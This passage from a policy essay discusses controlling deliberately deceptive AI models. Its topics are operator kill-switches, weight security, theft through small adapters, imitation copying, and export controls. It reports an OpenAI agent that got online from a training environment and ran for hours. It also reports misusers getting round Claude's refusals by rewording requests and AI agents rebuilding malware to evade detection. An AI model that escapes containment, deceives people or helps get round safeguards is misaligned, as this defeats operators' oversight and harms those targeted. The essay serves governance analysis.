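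If auditors find a problem, somebody has to be able to stop the system. This can be difficult even for a company that controls its own computers. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got online from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI had already strengthened its security after a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but those upgrades proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

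OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* lists the measures OpenAI described in November. The company now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a research model does reach the internet, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. OpenAI did not claim that its defences were impenetrable.

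OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the output also stops if the central system goes down. The second feature is worth copying, because a deceptive model should not keep producing output after it loses contact with the people who can stop it. A decoy phone left in a field may have no such contact, so it would need a timer to stop it instead.

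The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act, which may be long after the first bad message. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, and the command ran 50 copies of the clerk that each sent one message a minute, the enemy would receive 3,000 messages in that hour.

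OpenAI's experience is good evidence that an operator can build a way to quickly halt models on its own servers. It is much weaker evidence that isolation would contain a deceptive model, because such a model is useless until it can reach its target. The command could train the clerk offline but would eventually have to connect it to the outside world. OpenAI's measures also deal mainly with a model doing something its operators don't want. They would not stop a commander who wanted the clerk to do more than the approval allowed.

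When the three weeks are over, the command should delete the deceptive weights, including the backups and the contractor's copies. It should also delete the training dialogues, because someone could use them to rebuild the model. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. An agency could adapt that rule by requiring a separate review before each new operation.

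Even after someone orders the model deleted, it is hard to prove that it was. But it seems more likely that nobody will retire the model at all, because it cost money to train, it worked, and another command wants to use it.

### What developers allow

A developer can refuse to build a deceptive model or forbid customers to use one. Anthropic and OpenAI both have public rules against covert influence operations, and OpenAI enforced its rules by banning the Russian and Iranian accounts behind the false-front campaigns. Governments can get different terms. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses in January 2024. Five months later, Anthropic announced exceptions for selected government agencies, mainly to let them analyse foreign intelligence, though it kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns at the time. Public policies are a poor guide to what a government customer may do,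 because the developer and the government can agree to different terms in a private contract.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the limits of a developer's power clearer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's account of it at length. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before.

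Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions concerned deception, so the courts did not have to consider it. But Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, no matter how secret or sensitive the operation. Battlefield ruses are lawful, and US law gives intelligence agencies considerable room to deceive foreigners in peacetime, so a developer that accepts an "any lawful use" clause gives up most of its say over authorized deception, even if its public policy forbids it.

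The government responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a national security risk in the military supply chain, under two different laws. It also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Two courts then reached opposite results:

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
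| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Set aside the designation | Upheld the other designation, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety | The Pentagon had good grounds to see a risk in a supplier that restricts its product |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, also blocked the wider bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record of the government's evidence "slim" in its opening lines.

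The Washington majority interpreted a broader law. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress never meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

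The dispute has settled very little. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in November that the court would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can exclude a developer that refuses its terms. Excluding a developer is different from forcing it to supply a model, and the ruling does not decide whether a company may refuse to build one that lies. On the majority's reasoning, though, training a model to refuse military deception might look like the same kind of risk. A developer that refuses can keep its own model out of an operation, but the customer can use another supplier or download an open-weight model.

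Part of the Pentagon's case also discourages oversight. An internal memorandum cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Asking how someone used a model is a small part of an auditor's job, and suppliers will stop asking if the Pentagon treats the question as evidence that they are unreliable.

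The Pentagon had a reasonable worry about control. Anthropic denied having any remote "kill switch", but the majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version. If an agency relied on a supplier's updates, its deceptive model might start refusing orders or lying to analysts halfway through an operation. The agency could avoid this by keeping a fixed copy on its own computers, but it would then be responsible for protecting that copy.

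### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the world's most secretive organisations, failed to protect a piece of software much smaller than an AI system. The NSA had built EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and let an attacker take over a machine without its owner opening or clicking anything. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program online. The US government has never publicly explained how the group got it.

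Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On 12 May the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In late June a second attack, NotPetya, entered Ukraine through an update to accounting software and spread to companies around the world. It combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords, so it could also reach machines that had the fix. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

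The program worked as well for its new owners as it had for the NSA, and the agency could not recall it once it was public. A stolen deceptive model would also work as well for others as for its original owner, and it would be impossible to recall once public.

A deceptive model differs from EternalBlue in two ways. EternalBlue gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, while many open-weight models already lie when told to, so the loss of a deceptive model would do much less harm unless it were far better than those models. But no software update can stop people from believing a model that convincingly poses as a supply clerk, whereas computer owners could stop EternalBlue by installing Microsoft's update.

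The NSA had kept the flaw secret for years so that it could keep using it. An agency with an unusually persuasive model would have the same incentive to keep detection methods secret. If the model then leaked, everyone else would start without a defence. Starace and colleagues' rule on building detectors alongside deceptive models would reduce this danger.

### Guarding the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each should probably be able to stop.

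| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

RAND's advice includes keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, hardening the software through which people use the model, and preparing for disloyal staff. RAND judged that the fifth level was not yet achievable and would need new research and government help.

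A deceptive model intended for use against a major power needs that fifth level more than most commercial models do. Once the target suspects the model exists, stealing it becomes a top priority, because a copy would let the target's analysts learn how the model behaves and recognise its messages.

Limiting how fast data can leave the building is a useful precaution because it gives guards time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to steal at one megabyte per second. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take only about four and a half hours.

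The protection nearly disappears if the agency has put the deception in a LoRA adapter, which is far smaller than the model itself. This is the cheapest way to build a deceptive model, but it may also make the model the easiest to steal. A thief would need less than four minutes to copy out a 200-megabyte adapter, and could download the rest if the underlying model is open-weight.

Outsiders can't say exactly where the leading companies stand on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard that included limits on outgoing data, but it did not design the standard to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but neither gave a level on the scale. An agency that relies on a developer's security should ask which attackers that security has been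 tested against, and should not assume they include the country the agency plans to deceive.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can make a rough copy of a model without its weights by collecting its replies and training another model to imitate them. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University did this with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Their model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make.

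Models trained to imitate another system are usually worse than they look. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that imitation models picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its factual accuracy. Human raters were impressed at first, and only more careful tests exposed the gap.

That finding is more reassuring for a company that sells accurate answers than for an agency whose model succeeds by sounding right. If imitation copies a model's convincing manner better than its knowledge, it may copy much of what a deceiver needs. This is only a plausible worry, because Gudibande and colleagues did not test deception, and keeping up a cover story for weeks takes more than style.

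Companies can limit this kind of copying by blocking customers who send suspiciously many questions. The supply clerk can't block people as easily, because its purpose is to keep the enemy talking. An enemy officer who has recognized the deception can keep chatting for weeks and save every reply.

The NSA may have lost another tool in a similar way. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using a version of one of the agency's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec's best guess was that the group had built its version from traces of an American attack it had observed.

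How much an enemy can learn about the model depends on how much the model writes. A few hundred messages to one logistics officer would give the enemy little to train a model on, though they might be enough to recognise the same persona if it appeared again. A network of invented people posting on public forums all day would expose far more text, which anyone could collect. Scale is the main attraction of AI for influence operations, but it also makes the system easier to copy. Defenders can use the same posts to train a detector.

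### The cryptography findings

AI companies recently had to decide how to handle a dangerous discovery of their own. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA had announced that AI companies had told it of such discoveries, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

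The companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They want everyone to move to newer standards that lack these weaknesses, and they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

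Anthropic had made a different choice only months before. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The contrast suggests a sensible rule for deception research, which is to publish results about weaknesses that nobody can yet exploit and restrict results about those that would work on real people now.

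The December case shows that competing companies can agree to hold back a dangerous capability and consult the government about what to disclose. The secret may not last, however, because two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Outsiders also have to rely on the companies' own account of how well they have restricted access.

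Restriction makes sense in this case because it gives people time to adopt a fix that already exists. Delaying the spread of deceptive AI would help only if somebody used the time to prepare, for example by improving detectors or requiring digital signatures on military orders. Signatures could expose a forged command, though not an anonymous clerk. They also depend on cryptography, so armed forces that want to rely on them have their own reasons to move to the new standards quickly.

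## What export controls on comparable technology achieved

An agency that guards its own deceptive model cannot stop a company from selling a similar one abroad. Governments regulate such sales through export controls. Since the 1990s they have tried to control encryption, hacking tools, spyware and the weights of AI models, all as easy to copy as a deceptive model. The results were mostly disappointing, though for different reasons.

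### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of items subject to export controls, and one entry covers advanced AI chips. The entry needs a technical definition so that a seller and an inspector agree on whether a chip is covered. The main measure is a score that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it handles. The strictest category starts at 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000.

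A seller whose chip meets the definition needs a licence to export it to certain destinations. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The seller must also check who will use the chips and who owns the buyer. To help with this, BIS publishes the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply, even with items other buyers can get without one.

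Penalties give companies a reason to check their sales properly. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design technology to a Chinese customer that was an alias of a military university on the Entity List. BIS said Cadence had reason to know this. The company pleaded guilty and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allowed.

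Both cases involved a seller with a known address and a product that few companies can make. Software often meets neither condition. US rules also generally exempt software that its maker has already published, so giving a program away can be easier than selling it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition because American intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages. Companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser, using otherwise idle computers.

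The controls worked badly against code that nobody was selling. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, an email encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. In 1994 the State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but refused a licence for a floppy disk containing code printed in the book, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the code in.

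Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained of lost sales, and online shopping needed strong encryption. That May, a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on source code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then export most mass-market products after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

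The export controls on encryption probably did help American intelligence for some years, since most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. They did much less against anyone determined to get stronger encryption. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export-grade keys, which nobody had removed.

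Export controls might keep deceptive features out of ordinary products, but that would hardly affect a state determined to deceive its enemies if its intelligence service can download a model and train it to deceive.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and sensitive civilian goods, which each member writes into its own law. In December 2013 the group added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that repressive governments were using European surveillance products against dissidents.

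The definition covered software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

This described spyware well, but it also described much of the work of defending computers. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes code that exploits it. Sending the details to a foreign manufacturer to get the flaw fixed might then have required a licence. In May 2015, BIS proposed rules to put the controls into US law and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications.

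BIS never put that proposal into force. The US government asked the other members for changes, and in December 2017 they exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

European states had acted sooner, with mixed results. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked files revealed the company's dealings with governments such as Sudan's.

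A control on deceptive AI could hamper research on lie detectors in the same way. The 2017 amendment suggests a partial remedy, which is to exempt activities such as testing a detector rather than try to describe a harmless kind of model. Getting agreement would be harder, because Wassenaar members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. China and Israel are not members.

### Commercial spyware

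In November 2021 the United States tried restricting trade with named sellers instead of controlling a type of product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) announced the listing of four companies, including the Israeli firm NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, a program that takes over phones. The bureau cited evidence that NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, had supplied spyware to foreign governments. American companies now needed a licence to supply NSO, and Engadget's *US bans trade with security firm NSO Group over Pegasus spyware* reported that officials would refuse applications by default.

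The listing restricts what NSO can buy from America but not its exports, which need approval from Israel's defence ministry. Within weeks of the US decision, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The timing suggests that American pressure helped, although Israel had its own reasons to act after the Pegasus scandal.

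NSO survived, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had taken control of it. It was still on the Entity List in June 2026, according to AI Analytics' *SpyLedger dossier · Mercenary spyware* (2026), but the United States had not frozen its assets or prohibited all dealings with it.

Britain and France began a broader effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. Its code of practice, which more than 20 states supported in 2025, asks governments to regulate the spyware trade and supervise their own use of the tools. The code is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Israel did not sign the founding declaration. The trade continues, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes commercial spyware vendors among the users the company caught misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

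Listing NSO let officials avoid the technical argument that had delayed the intrusion-software rules, because they only had to show what one company had done. The listing also put pressure on NSO because it depended on American suppliers and investors. A foreign intelligence service that builds its own spyware would lose much less from being listed.

### AI model weights

The closest precedent for controlling a deceptive model is an export rule that nobody enforced. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations (JD Supra, 2025). The law firm Steptoe calls it the first export control on model weights.

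That threshold would have missed most of the deceptive models in experiments so far. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Its weights are also public, so it would have been exempt at any size.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations. But the administration did not formally repeal the rule, so it remained in law for 18 months while officials did not enforce it. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office decided that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Congress should have had the chance to review. The law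 firm Pillsbury then advised exporters to keep checking whether their transactions complied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security finally issued the repeal on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal also removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody enforced the control, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

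The new rule controls computing power instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also sees a high risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will pass chips on, so the rule requires licences for chips going to those countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US.

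BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers that justify the rule. But "significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H100 chips, and a developer can train a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100. The rule may slow a rival building a leading general model from scratch, but it will do almost nothing to stop someone from making an existing model more deceptive.

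### Three definitions of deceptive AI

Any new control would need a definition of deceptive AI. It could refer to a system's training purpose, its measured performance or its end use. Three hypothetical products show how these would work:

- A decoy generator, trained on real phone traffic, imitates a building full of soldiers.
- A customer-service model, trained to keep refunds low, has learned to misstate the company's policy.
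- An influence system uses prompts to make an ordinary downloadable model pose as local people on a foreign country's forums.

| Definition | Decoy generator | Customer-service model | Influence system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trained it to deceive | Includes it, unless the seller calls it a simulator | Misses it, though it lies | Misses it, because the deception is in the prompt |
| It deceives in more than a set share of tests | Needs a separate test for signals | May include it, along with many honest businesses' models | Scores the model but ignores the fake accounts |
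| The buyer will use it for military, intelligence or covert influence work | Includes a sale to an army but not to a private company | Leaves it alone | Includes it only if the seller learns the real use |

A definition based on **training purpose** depends on the developer's stated intent. The seller of the decoy generator could describe it as software for testing phone networks, which might be true for some customers. The definition would also cover many model organisms made to test detectors, repeating the mistake in the first rules on intrusion software. But it would miss the influence system, the product governments have most reason to worry about, because nobody trained its model to deceive.

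**Measured performance** sounds more objective, and it works well for chips, which score the same whoever buys them. But the models that lied most readily in KnownLieBench succeeded with 5% of their instructed lies to wary customers and 43% of those to trusting ones. If the control applied above a success rate of 30%, whether it covered an average model from that group would depend on which customers the tester chose.

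A test that counted lies instead of successes would avoid this problem, but it would also cover many ordinary models that lie when told to. An exporter could also train a model to perform badly on the official test. The decoy generator would need a different test, and software that realistically simulates traffic for a phone company might pass it just as easily.

**End use** seems the best basis for a control because it depends on who will be deceived and why, which the training method and test score don't reveal. It leaves the customer-service model to consumer law and distinguishes an army's decoys from a company's. It can still cover too much. For example, a translation tool for a foreign ministry might be covered because one department runs fake accounts. A licensing office could approve such harmless sales, but the company would have to apply for each one.

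A more serious weakness is that buyers lie about their plans. In one case Anthropic investigated, a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia was disguised as a tool against disinformation. The operator had used Claude to build it, and when Claude refused a request, he negotiated milder wording and carried on. A seller who checked only the stated use could have concluded that the platform was for defence.

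### Russian users of American AI

An end-use rule can do little to control a general model that people reach over the internet, as Russian operators have already shown. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but its September 2026 report describes Russian users using it for espionage, propaganda, weapons work and buying restricted goods.

The espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) reports that the targets included Ukrainian defence bodies and drone suppliers. The operation used AI to build sites that imitated government bodies and to send phishing emails. When security software detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt the program until it went undetected.

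In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, so that Russian talking points sounded like local journalism. He also forged government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that might have led the security forces to act against them, but the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic rated the campaign 4 on the six-point Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the material every day and other outlets carried it.

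The weapons cases included freelancers in Russia working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier, models were much worse at improving drone or missile software. An export control that named these abilities would have needed updating within months.

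A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to get around European export controls. He wanted German-made magnetic sensors, which he said a customer needed for biomedical work. Claude helped him find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and write emails that hid the intended users. His briefings to his director openly described routing goods through a third country to avoid the controls. Anthropic notes that individual requests for price quotes or supplier names looked ordinary. An export official who saw only one sale would also have had difficulty recognizing the scheme.

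Anthropic banned the accounts, as it would for any breach of its terms. The Russian buyer had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to get past Anthropic's regional restrictions. In a separate biology case, in a country Anthropic doesn't name, the operator of a service reselling access to Claude returned within days of being banned. He later had the service send biology requests to models with fewer safeguards.

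Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, criticised the Trump administration for not acting on the companies' warnings. Government help in tracing front companies and resellers would be useful. But even if American companies blocked every Russian user, the operators could switch to a model with downloadable weights. The bans were still of some use because they delayed the operators and gave investigators evidence to share with other companies.

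### What controls could still reach

Governments would do better to control what a general model does not supply, such as specialised training data. Anyone can have a model invent dialogues between a spy and a supply officer, but few people have records of which stories a real headquarters believed, how long it believed them and what exposed them. A government could restrict exports of those records and of detailed profiles of real targets. This would not stop theft, but it could deter contractors from selling the records or reusing them for a foreign client.

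Services are easier to find because they need staff, contracts and payment. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It linked the Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. Governments could restrict exports to such firms, as the United States did with NSO. The effect would depend on how much the firms needed foreign suppliers. Officials would also need their own evidence before relying on a company's attribution.

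American controls on sensitive civilian technology have a gap for software used remotely. For years, BIS held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export if they couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the November 2026 rule narrows this position without abandoning it. An American company might therefore be able to host a deceptive model for a foreign ministry without an export licence for the software. US arms rules are stricter and generally require approval to help foreign forces use military equipment, but it is unclear whether a chatbot would count as military equipment. Congress or the regulators could close the gap by requiring a licence to build or run deceptive systems for foreign governments, wherever the server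 is.

Finished military systems suit export controls best. Rugged decoy boxes with mission-planning software have a manufacturer, serial numbers and a delivery address, so a government can require the buyer to promise not to resell them and send inspectors to count them. The Pentagon expects its decoy phones to have commercial uses, so a licensing rule would need to distinguish the civilian version, perhaps by requiring it to omit the mission-planning software and the records of how soldiers use their phones.
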